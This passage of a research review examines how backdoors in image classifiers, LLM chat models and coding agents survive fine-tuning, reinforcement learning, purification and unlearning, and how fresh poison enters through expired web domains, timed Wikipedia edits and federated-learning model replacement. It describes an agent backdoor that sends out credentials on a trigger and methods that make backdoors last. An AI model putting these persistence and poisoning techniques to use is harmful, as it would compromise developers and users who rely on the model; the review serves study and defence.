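However, they count an angle of about 70 degrees as a right angle, which they say is generally accepted for deep networks because of their complexity. The cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, so clean training could still have a real effect in either direction. Zhu and colleagues, for example, nearly eliminated a BadNets backdoor on the same dataset with ordinary fine-tuning.

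Zhang, Cheng and colleagues examined 12 defences, and each failed against at least one attack. The defences were especially weak when the gradients were far from perpendicular. This may be because, in the formula, an angle well below 90 degrees makes the inner product positive, so clean training partly reinforces the backdoor.

The same mechanism appears in how language models respond to different triggers. Cao and colleagues backdoored chat models to comply with harmful requests and found that the trigger's length affected how well the backdoor survived retraining. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors with short triggers hardly worked after one round of renewed safety training, while those with long triggers still had a high ASR after several.

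With a short trigger, the harmful request still dominated the model's internal representations. Training the model to refuse the plain request therefore also taught it to refuse the triggered one, so the inner product was presumably negative. A long trigger probably changes the representations enough to separate the triggered request from the plain one. According to the survey, such long triggers are unlikely to look natural in practice.

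### Coding agents after two stages of training

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this account most directly, using agents that repair software. In the scenario it studies, an attacker supplies a backdoored model, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor turns the model into an agent. Companies do build products from other companies' models. Cursor, for example, made its coding model Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further.

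When a piece of code contained a short trigger comment, the agent sent a file of passwords and other credentials to the attacker's server. The researchers planted this backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and its attack success rate was 100% in each.

They then trained the model as a developer would. They first fine-tuned it with 3,000 supervised updates on 5,000 recordings of agents solving coding tasks, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agent received full reward for solving a task, partial reward for a code change that resembled the right one, and none if it changed nothing.

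The table shows the ASR after each stage. In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, and in the "early trigger" test it appeared at the first possible point. The attacker had trained the "prepared" models further before release to help the backdoor last.

| Model size | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after fine-tuning | Early trigger, after reinforcement learning |
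|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| | Prepared | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| | Prepared | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| | Prepared | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Fine-tuning by Zhan and colleagues removed most of the ordinary backdoor but never all of it. The attack success rate fell much more than in Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench tests, where it stayed above 90%. The amount of training probably explains part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned at the same learning rate they had used to plant the backdoor, while Boisvert and colleagues used a tenth of their original rate. Zhan and colleagues also trained for about ten times as many steps.

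Reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate very little. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so most of the differences are only one or two cases. The rises from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42% are larger, but Zhan and colleagues can't explain them and don't know whether they would recur.

Reinforcement learning had a hundredth of fine-tuning's learning rate here and a twentieth of its steps, so it probably moved the parameters much less. This result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't remove backdoors, though other evidence also suggests that it leaves them in place. Zhan and colleagues report that the current version of *Malice in Agentland* includes reinforcement learning with a reward for the final result, which made the agents better at their tasks but left the ASR essentially unchanged, as Boisvert and colleagues had predicted.

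A developer might have noticed something wrong with the largest model, because it solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard coding test before the attack and only 6.7% afterwards. There was no such drop to notice in the smaller models, because their clean versions solved none of the problems and their backdoored versions solved a few.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues derived two factors from the formula. A backdoor's strength is higher the lower its loss is before clean training begins. Gradient compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor's gradient:

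compatibility = (g_clean · g_backdoor) / length of g_backdoor

To test the effects of backdoor strength and compatibility, researchers made many versions of one backdoored model, varying one factor while holding the other nearly constant. After the same fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) of 23%, while the strongest had rates of up to 95%. Higher compatibility also tended to go with a higher ASR, but the pattern was less regular.

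A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) at release is a poor measure of its strength, because it can't exceed 100%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary backdoor worked every time, yet the prepared version had a backdoor loss about 30 times lower. A stronger backdoor can weaken more before the model's answer changes.

Compatibility was negative for the ordinary backdoor at all three sizes, so the formula correctly predicted that clean training would erode it. Compatibility was positive for all three prepared models, but clean training eroded their backdoors too. The measurement applies only to the moment of release, and the researchers took it on the attacker's clean data, not the developer's.

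The two factors also don't explain the differences between models. The prepared 30-billion-parameter model had the highest strength and compatibility, but its ASR after fine-tuning was half that of the 7-billion-parameter one. The factors seem more useful for comparing versions of the same model.

In some failed attempts at preparation, the agent sent out the credentials even without the trigger, in one case on 99% of clean inputs. Clean fine-tuning reduced these models' attack success rate to zero within one pass through the data, probably because sending out the credentials caused errors on ordinary examples.

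The choice of data also made a large difference. When Zhan and colleagues continued to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 5,000 recordings for another 3,100 updates, the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Another 3,100 updates on new recordings reduced it to 2%. The old recordings probably had less effect because the model had already fitted them, so their gradients had become small.

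This is encouraging for a developer whose updates bring in new data, but the comparison isn't a fair one because the new recordings were of failed attempts at coding tasks, whereas the old ones were of successes. Training on failures may have made the agent worse at its job, and the researchers didn't establish whether it had.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's data, the developer's data and the test cases partly overlapped. The ordinary backdoor kept an attack success rate of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest one, compared with 20% and 8% in the later version. Such overlap is plausible in practice, since attackers and developers may both use public datasets.

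### Backdoors prepared to last

The gap between ordinary and prepared backdoors is even wider in smaller language models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues planted backdoors in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews, and the trigger made them refuse to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, followed by programming and mathematics problems.

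In their summary, ordinary backdoors lose 50 to 70% of their original effect over several rounds, but individual results varied far more. After training on the film reviews alone, the attack success rate of a BadNets-style backdoor fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the middle one, and from 46% to 0% in the largest. A backdoor made by editing the weights directly lost almost none of its effect in the two larger models, but it had worked only about half the time before the updates.

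The prepared backdoor had an ASR of 99% or 100% in all three models after both rounds, even though the attacker didn't know what the later tasks would be. The outcome was the same whether the film reviews came before or after the other tasks, and whether the attacker built the backdoor around film reviews or mathematics.

Zhan and colleagues tried the same kind of preparation on their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, using the overlapping data, and it helped much less. The ASR after fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own preparation. Combining the two preparations raised it to 100%. A method that makes a backdoor persist almost perfectly in a small classifier therefore may not do so in an agent, but an attacker can try more than one method.

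### Why did a positive similarity not protect the backdoor?

Cui and colleagues attribute their result to gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients. In the smallest model, the similarity was 0.60 for the prepared backdoor, whose ASR stayed at 100%, and 0.20 for the ordinary one, whose ASR fell to 70%. They describe 0.20 as a conflict between the two tasks. But 0.20 is positive, so by the first-order formula clean training should have slightly strengthened that backdoor.

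One explanation is that the updates were too large for the formula. Cui and colleagues derive a limit on the backdoor loss that allows for this:

loss after ≤ loss before + (β/2)Δ² − kΔs

Δ is the size of the total parameter change, and s is the gradient similarity. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and k combines the remaining constants. The protective term grows in proportion to Δ and the harmful term in proportion to Δ², so when s is positive but small, a large enough update can make the harmful term exceed the protective one.

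If β and k are both 1, for example, the two terms cancel at Δ = 0.4 when the similarity is 0.20, and at Δ = 1.2 when it is 0.60. The limit guarantees that updates smaller than this don't raise the backdoor loss, but larger ones may. Tripling the similarity therefore triples the size of update up to which the guarantee holds.

Another explanation is that the first-order formula needs gradients with respect to the model's parameters, but Cui and colleagues used gradients with respect to the final layer's representations of words, which are far smaller and easier to compare. Their proof connects the two by assuming a fixed ratio between them. If the ratio varies, the similarity could be 0.20 in the final layer and negative across the parameters.

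A similarity of 0.20 also corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues would count as a right angle. The similarity may therefore be close enough to zero that other effects decided the result. Two triggers in one small model are too few to show how much similarity a backdoor needs.

### Methods that prevent forgetting

Methods that help a model keep its old skills can also preserve a backdoor. One method penalises changes to important parameters, and freezing part of the model has a similar effect. Another method, replay, mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training data.

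Cui and colleagues compared replay and freezing in their largest model, after it had learned programming and mathematics:

| Update method | ASR of prepared backdoor | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuning with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Freezing part of the model | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most, but it also damaged the model's original skill most. Freezing preserved both almost completely, but the model learned very little programming.

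According to the formula, every replayed film review strengthened this backdoor, even though the reviews were clean, because the backdoor's gradient was similar to that of the film-review task. An ordinary backdoor would not benefit in this way, which fits the results. With the same replay, a backdoor whose trigger the attacker had chosen only because it was easy to learn fell from 77% to 29% in the middle-sized model. Replay therefore protects backdoors that are aligned with the replayed task, and may help to remove others.

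An experiment on image classifiers shows why some backdoors survive updates even without a special method to make them last. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani trained a network on five tasks in turn with a replay-based method. Over the last four tasks, the weights of 200 neurons that were important for the first task changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. The tasks used largely different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks.

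A backdoor that depends on these stable neurons can survive many updates. Guo and colleagues' prepared backdoors had high success rates under all six training methods they tested. Their ordinary backdoors had failed under a method that trains the network to reproduce its earlier answers on new inputs. Since those inputs contained no trigger, the network's earlier answers to them were normal, and reproducing them did not preserve the backdoor.

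Attackers can also use training methods that reduce forgetting. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) reports that several known backdoors resisted fine-tuning better when the attacker combined such methods with training towards a flat minimum. This undermines defences that work by pushing a network out of a sharp minimum, because a network backdoored this way may not be in one.

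### Backdoors that gradient descent cannot change

In theory, an attacker can make the gradient on clean data exactly zero. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss and however long the training. The new network is only a few times larger.

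The proof combines three copies of the old network into a new one that outputs their majority answer. Changing a single weight can alter only one copy's answer, and the other two still form a majority. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight alone, so all its entries are zero. A gradient update therefore changes no weights, and in this case the ensemble preserves the backdoor.

This construction would be a poor attack on a company that updates its models, because the updates would have no effect on ordinary answers either, and the company would soon notice. The proof applies only to losses calculated from the network's output. Many training procedures also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which would still change the network.

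A backdoor triggered by a digital signature is a more practical danger. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan-approval model from a supplier who keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can alter minor details of any application so that they form a valid signature, which makes the model approve the loan. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find a new input that triggers the backdoor, even after seeing examples.

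The part of the network that checks for signatures gives the same negative result for every ordinary application. Its weights therefore have zero gradients on clean data in most natural versions of the design, while the rest of the network learns normally. The bank could update the model every month and see it improve without changing the backdoor.

This guarantee covers a bank that only tests or fine-tunes the model. Someone who examined the weights might recognise the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors for some simple kinds of network that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data, again under cryptographic assumptions. But they leave open whether these backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent.

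## What remains in a model whose backdoor seems to be gone?

Clean training can bring a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) close to zero while leaving most of what the model learned about the trigger in place. Suppose one neuron in the traffic-sign classifier outputs 10 when it detects a yellow square. The last layer multiplies this by 1 and adds it to the score for "speed limit". The red octagon gives "stop" a score of 6, so the classifier labels the sign "speed limit".

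If further training halves the multiplier, "Stop" wins 6 to 5 and the ASR drops from 100% to 0%, but the neuron detects yellow squares as well as before. The backdoor returns if later training raises the multiplier above 0.6, or if a larger sticker makes the neuron output 13. A classifier that never had the backdoor has no such neuron and would first have to learn to detect yellow squares.

In this example, training has suppressed the backdoor without removing it. If the backdoor had been removed, the model would respond to the trigger as a clean model does, and would relearn the backdoor as slowly as a clean model would learn it. The attack success rate is the same whether the backdoor is suppressed or removed.

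### How quickly purified models relearn

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether purified image classifiers relearn a backdoor faster than clean ones. They purified the classifiers with FT-SAM, Feature Shift Tuning and three other methods. I-BAU trains a network to resist patterns that mislead it, ANP prunes suspicious neurons, and BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and teaches the network to ignore it. Four of the five researchers had developed Feature Shift Tuning.

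After purification, they trained each network for five more epochs on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned. The original training set had contained about 2,500 poisoned images. These are the average ASRs for four backdoors on CIFAR-10:

| Network | ASR before further training | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Purified with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
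| Purified with I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Purified with FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Purified with Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Purified with BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Before the further training, the network purified with Feature Shift Tuning had the same average attack success rate as the clean network. Five epochs later, its average rate was more than 90 percentage points higher than the clean network's.

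The clean network serves as a comparison because enough poisoned data will backdoor any network. Min and colleagues used only five images for the BadNets backdoor because ten would have significantly raised the clean network's attack success rate (ASR) too. The purified networks therefore needed fewer poisoned images than the clean network to learn the backdoor, which is hard to explain unless part of it had survived.

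The backdoors didn't always return. In a larger network purified with I-BAU, the attack success rate of BadNets rose only to 18%. When the original poison ratio was 1%, the success rate of Blend stayed below 1% after ANP. But most backdoors came back on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as well, with 10 to 35 poisoned images.

### What the lasting defences did differently

Exact purification trains the network on images with the real trigger and correct labels, so the defender has to know the trigger. Min and colleagues included it to test whether lasting removal is possible at all.

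To see why it lasted, they mixed the weights of each purified network with those of the backdoored network it came from:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored network + t × purified network

With the ordinary methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture, whereas with exact purification it stayed low until that share passed 80%. The ordinary methods had apparently stopped at the first weights with a low attack success rate, and a little training from there could restore the backdoor.

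Path-Aware Minimization, their own method, tries to get further away without knowing the trigger. It uses BTI's reconstructed trigger, and each training step changes the weights w as follows:

new w = w − η∇L(w + ρd)

Here η is the learning rate, d is the unit vector pointing towards the backdoored weights, and ρ sets how far to move in that direction. L is the loss on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. FT-SAM shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on clean data, whereas this method shifts them back towards the backdoored weights, so the network has to learn to classify images correctly even there. When BTI was combined with FT-SAM, the ASR still returned to at least 92% for all four backdoors.

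The method lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. Its effectiveness also depends on ρ. For the Blend backdoor, the ASR after further training was 33% with ρ at 0.1 and 3% with ρ at 0.5. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the researchers used different values of ρ for different attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this, so they suggest choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy above a set limit.

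### Measuring a backdoor that no longer works

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured the residue directly. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares how neurons respond to triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one, the same network after a defence, and a clean one. It considers only the neurons most involved in the backdoor. In each layer, it is

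(S_defended − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S_defended is the similarity between the defended network's responses and the backdoored network's, and S_clean is the same for the clean network. The researchers average the result over all layers. A clean network scores 0 and an untreated backdoored one scores 1. If S_defended is 0.8 and S_clean is 0.3, for example, the coefficient is 0.71.

Defended networks kept high coefficients even when their ASR was close to zero. The coefficient was notably high for Feature Shift Tuning, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the method's new final layer, since it cuts the old features off from the output but leaves them in the network. I-BAU and FT-SAM had lower coefficients, but networks purified with them readily relearned their backdoors in Min and colleagues' test, so a lower coefficient may not indicate much protection.

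Zhu and colleagues also showed that slightly altered triggers can set off a suppressed backdoor without any change to the weights. On CIFAR-10, the defense FT-SAM had reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of seven backdoors to 4.4%. Altered triggers raised it to 96.0% for an attacker who could read the network's weights, and to 75.1% for one who could only send it images and see its scores. Random noise was a poor remedy for the Blend backdoor, whose ASR stayed between 57% and 75% even with enough noise to lower accuracy to about 70%.

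These figures overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because small, carefully chosen changes can fool clean networks too. Across four combinations of network and dataset, an attacker who could read the weights succeeded 79.3% of the time against defended networks and 61.7% of the time against networks that had never had a backdoor. Only the difference, about 18 percentage points, is evidence that some of the backdoor remained. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet (71.0% versus 39.8%) and smaller on CIFAR-10 (93.9% versus 85.0%).

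Min and colleagues ran a similar test with changes designed not to affect clean networks. The changes raised the ASR of purified networks by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean ones. This is better evidence that the purified networks still contained the backdoor. But preparing the changes required a copy of the purified network, which an outside attacker may not have. Changes prepared for one purification method had an average ASR of 32.1% against networks purified with the other methods.

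### Vision-language models

The newest evidence comes from models that answer questions about images or describe them. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made such models write "you have been hacked lol". They then treated a 7-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-1.5, with older defences and fine-tuned it on poisoned examples again. The treated models regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned examples, compared with roughly 300 in the original training data.

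This is weaker evidence than the results on image classifiers. Yang and colleagues didn't report the same test on a model that had never been backdoored, so 50 examples might have been enough to plant the backdoor in a clean model. They also tested only two older defences. The pruning method CLP left ASRs of 51% and 60%, so only Fine-Pruning, with ASRs of 0.6% and 3.7%, made the backdoors seem to be gone.

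Their analysis of the weights compared the changes that backdoored and clean fine-tuning make to the same pre-trained model. Most of the main directions of change in the backdoored model were within 30 degrees of one in the clean model, but a few were more than 70 degrees from any of them. Deleting these unusual directions brought the ASR to 0% for all six attacks. Deleting the same number at random left average ASRs between 37% and 71%, so the unusual directions matter to the backdoor.

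The four older defences left at least 93% of the weight change along these directions in place, measured by its squared size. Fine-Pruning, one of the four, had reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 99.4% to 0.6% but barely altered the weight changes behind the attack.

Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, deletes these directions and, as expected, left at most 17% of the weight change along them. The more informative results are that the ASR was 0% in all 24 main tests and that the backdoor came back much more slowly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on poisoned data again.

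### Unlearning the poisoned examples

A developer who finds the poisoned examples after training can use machine unlearning instead of retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning updates the model's parameters to try to make it behave as if it had never been trained on those examples. Developers first wanted this so they could delete personal data on request.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, which is more than a developer would usually have. None of the methods undid all the attacks, and how well each one worked depended on the attack and the task. The researchers concluded that unlearning currently has little advantage over retraining without the poison.

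They also devised a test that can find traces of training data even if the model's answers look normal. Before training, they add random noise ξ to some images and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they calculate for each image

I = (g · ξ) / (ε × length of g)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has kept nothing of the noise, these values average about zero. An average clearly above zero means that a trace remains. The noise has almost no effect on accuracy and has no target answer, so neither clean accuracy nor an ASR would reveal the trace.

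Later work is somewhat more favourable to unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) reports that most unlearning methods reduced the attack success rate of a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier to a low level when they were given all 5,000 poisoned images. Results were inconsistent when the attacker had changed labels without adding a trigger, and one method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000. A low attack success rate also doesn't show whether the networks would quickly relearn the backdoor.

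*Delta-Influence* (2024) presents a way to find poisoned training examples so that the developer can retrain the model without the ones it finds. Someone must first notice at least one input that the model gets wrong because of the attack.

### What a small residue means in use

A backdoor that works only occasionally can still do serious damage, because an attacker may have many chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

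1 − (1 − p)^n

Zhan and colleagues measured attack success rates of 20% and 7% in coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At 20%, ten triggered inputs give an 89% chance of at least one success, and at 7% the chance is still 52%. One success can be enough for an attacker who wants a file of passwords.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which often isn't true. Suppose the backdoor always works on 20% of street signs and never on the rest. Ten signs chosen at random give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one success, but ten photographs of the same sign give only about 20%. An attacker with a copy of the model can use it beforehand to find a sign that works, and then succeed almost every time.

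Even a measured ASR of 0% leaves some doubt. If a backdoor fails in all of 100 independent tests, its true ASR could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and ten attempts at that rate would have a 26% chance of at least one success. Yang and colleagues used 512 images in each main test, so their 0% results are compatible with a true ASR of up to about 0.6%. A hundred attempts at that rate would have a 44% chance of at least one success.

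### What a defender can still measure

Nearly all of these measurements require the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. The backdoor existence coefficient also requires a clean network and the original backdoored one. A defender who knew the trigger well enough to measure the ASR could use exact purification, the most reliable remedy in Min and colleagues' tests.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can try to reconstruct it, preferably from the earliest copy of the model, before the backdoor has faded. The reconstruction may be incomplete. Using BTI's reconstructions brought the average attack success rate below 2% but did not stop the backdoors from returning.

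A defender can also examine the weights with OrthoPurify, which needs the original pre-trained weights, the suspect model and a small set of clean examples (64 in the main tests). The defender briefly fine-tunes the pre-trained model on these examples, then looks for directions in the suspect model's weight change that are more than 50 degrees away from the directions in the clean model's weight change. Legitimate training on different data might also produce such directions, so finding one doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. An attacker can also train a backdoor to stay closer to the clean directions. When Yang and colleagues tried this, they had to lower the threshold to 20 degrees to remove the backdoor.

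The defender can also plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and try the planned update or purification on it, much as Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest for pretraining. After measuring the ASR, the defender can train the purified copy and a clean model on a few poisoned examples and compare how fast they learn the backdoor. If the known backdoor survives or quickly returns, the procedure is inadequate. Even if it does neither, a different backdoor might survive, so the defender should try several kinds of trigger and a low poison ratio.

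Finally, a defender can watch for the damage a backdoor causes. A log of the servers an agent contacts can reveal a leak even if no one knows the trigger, but only after the backdoor has worked.

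## Can regular updates bring new poison in?

Every update that helps a model forget an old backdoor also brings in new data, which somebody may have poisoned. Most studies of persistence leave out this risk. Li and colleagues, for example, poisoned the data once and kept all later updates clean. But developers usually keep collecting data for a deployed model from the same sources, so an attacker who poisoned the data once may be able to do it again.

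Whether updates help overall depends on how often poison arrives and how long each backdoor lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each monthly update of the traffic-sign classifier has a 5% chance of planting a backdoor, which then works in that month's version and the next three. The current version has a working backdoor if any of the last four updates planted one. If the months are independent, the probability is

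1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

or 18.5%. If the original training data had a 30% chance of planting a backdoor, regular updates eventually lower the company's risk. If that chance was only 5%, they more than triple it.

One attacker can poison every month's data, so the months may not be independent. Each update then renews the backdoor before it has faded, much as shuffled poison did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

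### Buying a way into the next download

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines two cheap ways to poison data that developers collect repeatedly. The first is to buy expired web domains. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so anyone who buys an expired domain can choose which images later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000.

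An attack can succeed with far fewer images. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images but kept the captions, then trained a model that matches images with text. The attack needed no trigger and made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

In this attack, the danger comes from downloading the listed images again, because the new owners of expired domains can supply different ones. A company that retrains on the copy it downloaded years ago still uses the original images. The researchers bought several expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

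Publishers can prevent the attack by listing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the image does. Six of the datasets in the study now include one. But harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison data, and found none. They checked only two datasets, and their last copy of LAION-400M dated from August 2022, so the search doesn't rule out other or later attacks.

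### Editing Wikipedia at the right moment

The second way to introduce poison is to exploit datasets that copy a changing source on a schedule. English Wikipedia releases a snapshot of its articles twice a month, and developers train on these snapshots because Wikipedia forbids automated copying of the live site. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if editors revert it minutes later.

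Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited every article once, at the best time, could alter 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They calculated this from 18 months of past edits and reversions, without making any edits. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would block anyone who edited on that scale. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could try again after a reversion.

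The 6.5% is more useful as a success rate per edit. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough. To get that many into one snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits. That would be hard to do unnoticed, but the attacker could try again at the next snapshot, less than three weeks later. Wikipedias in other languages may be easier targets. Of the 35 in the study, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

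Once editors revert a malicious edit, the next snapshot no longer contains it. Retraining from scratch on each new snapshot therefore removes the old poison, but if the existing model is only fine-tuned on each snapshot, the poison's effect remains until later training erases it.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without sharing their data. Phone companies use it, for example, to improve next-word suggestions on keyboards. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random group of participants, each of them trains it on private data, and the server averages the changes they send back. Federated learning therefore combines weight averaging with very frequent updates, and an attacker only needs to be a participant to try to poison the model.

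Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how one participant can defeat the averaging. The server calculates

new model = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + … + (L_m − G)]

where G is the current model, L₁ to L_m are the models that this round's m participants return, n is the total number of participants, and η sets how far each round moves the model. In one experiment, n was 100 and η was 1, so averaging reduced each participant's change to a hundredth of its size. The attacker multiplied their own change by 100 before sending it. The other participants' changes largely cancel out once the model is nearly trained, so the attacker's model replaced the joint one.

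After a single round, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was unaffected. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued to train the model. Backdoors faded faster when honest participants' data contained something similar to the trigger, such as a common phrase, and when the attack came early in training, because the model was still changing a lot.

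The attack success rate (ASR) didn't always decline steadily. In image classifiers, it dropped soon after the attack and then rose again, although the attacker had stopped. The attacker had used a low learning rate to stay close to the joint model. Honest training first moved the model away from the backdoored solution and later back towards a backdoored one. A single low ASR after an update is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is fading.

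An attacker who controls several participants can renew the backdoor. In a word-prediction task with about 83,000 participants, controlling eight was enough for an average attack success rate (ASR) of 50% over 100 rounds. The server picked 100 participants per round, so it would have picked one of the eight about once in those 100 rounds.

Separate attackers can have a similar effect without cooperating. In a test in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a different attacker inserted a backdoor with a different trigger every ten rounds. Each backdoor started with an ASR of nearly 100% and had almost disappeared by the time the next one arrived, so the model was seldom free of backdoors for long. After 30 rounds without a new attack, the ASR was close to zero for every trigger on two of the four datasets, but at least one trigger still worked on each of the other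 two.

Later attacks fade more slowly. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) compared an ordinary backdoor with one designed to last, using a model that predicts the next word of Reddit posts. After the attacker stopped, the ordinary backdoor's ASR fell below 50% within 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. The longer-lasting backdoor's ASR stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. This was their most striking result, and they say their backdoors typically last twice as long as those from the best earlier attacks.

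Researchers disagree about which attacks are more realistic. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) treats attacks in a single round as more practical, because an attacker can't count on the server picking the same participants repeatedly. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic, because it normally requires precise control over how the server combines the changes. The answer probably depends on whether the server limits the size of each change. Zhang, Panda and colleagues applied this limit in all their experiments, and an attacker using the ordinary attack then had to take part in at least 40 rounds to reach an ASR of 100% for every trigger.

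### What robust averaging achieves

Limiting the size of each change is one way to stop a single participant from dominating the average. Another is to take the median of each parameter's changes instead of the mean. If four participants send changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for a parameter and an attacker sends 50, the mean is 10.16 but the median is 0.2.

Taking the median also leaves out honest participants whose data are unusual, and learning from such people is a main purpose of federated learning. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, the median lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. The median is also hard to combine with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects participants' privacy by letting the server see only the total of their changes.

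Krum, another method, adopts the one submitted model that is closest to its neighbours. This helped the attacker because honest models were widely scattered. An attacker who submitted several backdoored models close to the current joint model was likely to have one chosen, and that model then replaced the joint model without any averaging.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried limiting the size of each change and adding random noise to the average. The attack still worked for some triggers when the attacker controlled 5% of a round's participants. Settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much less accurate. These tests date from 2018 and cover only a few methods, and newer methods may do better.

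A server that can see individual changes could also track each participant over time. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) proposes removing participants whose models don't make progress from round to round the way honestly trained models should. This method is meant to catch saboteurs, who send harmful changes without really training. It may not catch a backdoor attacker, who does train towards a consistent goal.

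### One poisoned update may be enough

An attacker with more control over a single update may not need to tamper with later ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* reports both a continuing and a one-time attack on an image classifier that learned five tasks in turn. In the continuing attack, malicious code altered the training of every task. In the one-time attack, the attacker controlled only the first task and placed the backdoor in the neurons that mattered most for that task. The average attack success rate over the five tasks was 92% for the continuing attack and 90% for the one-time attack. Three ordinary backdoors faded and averaged 73% to 75%.

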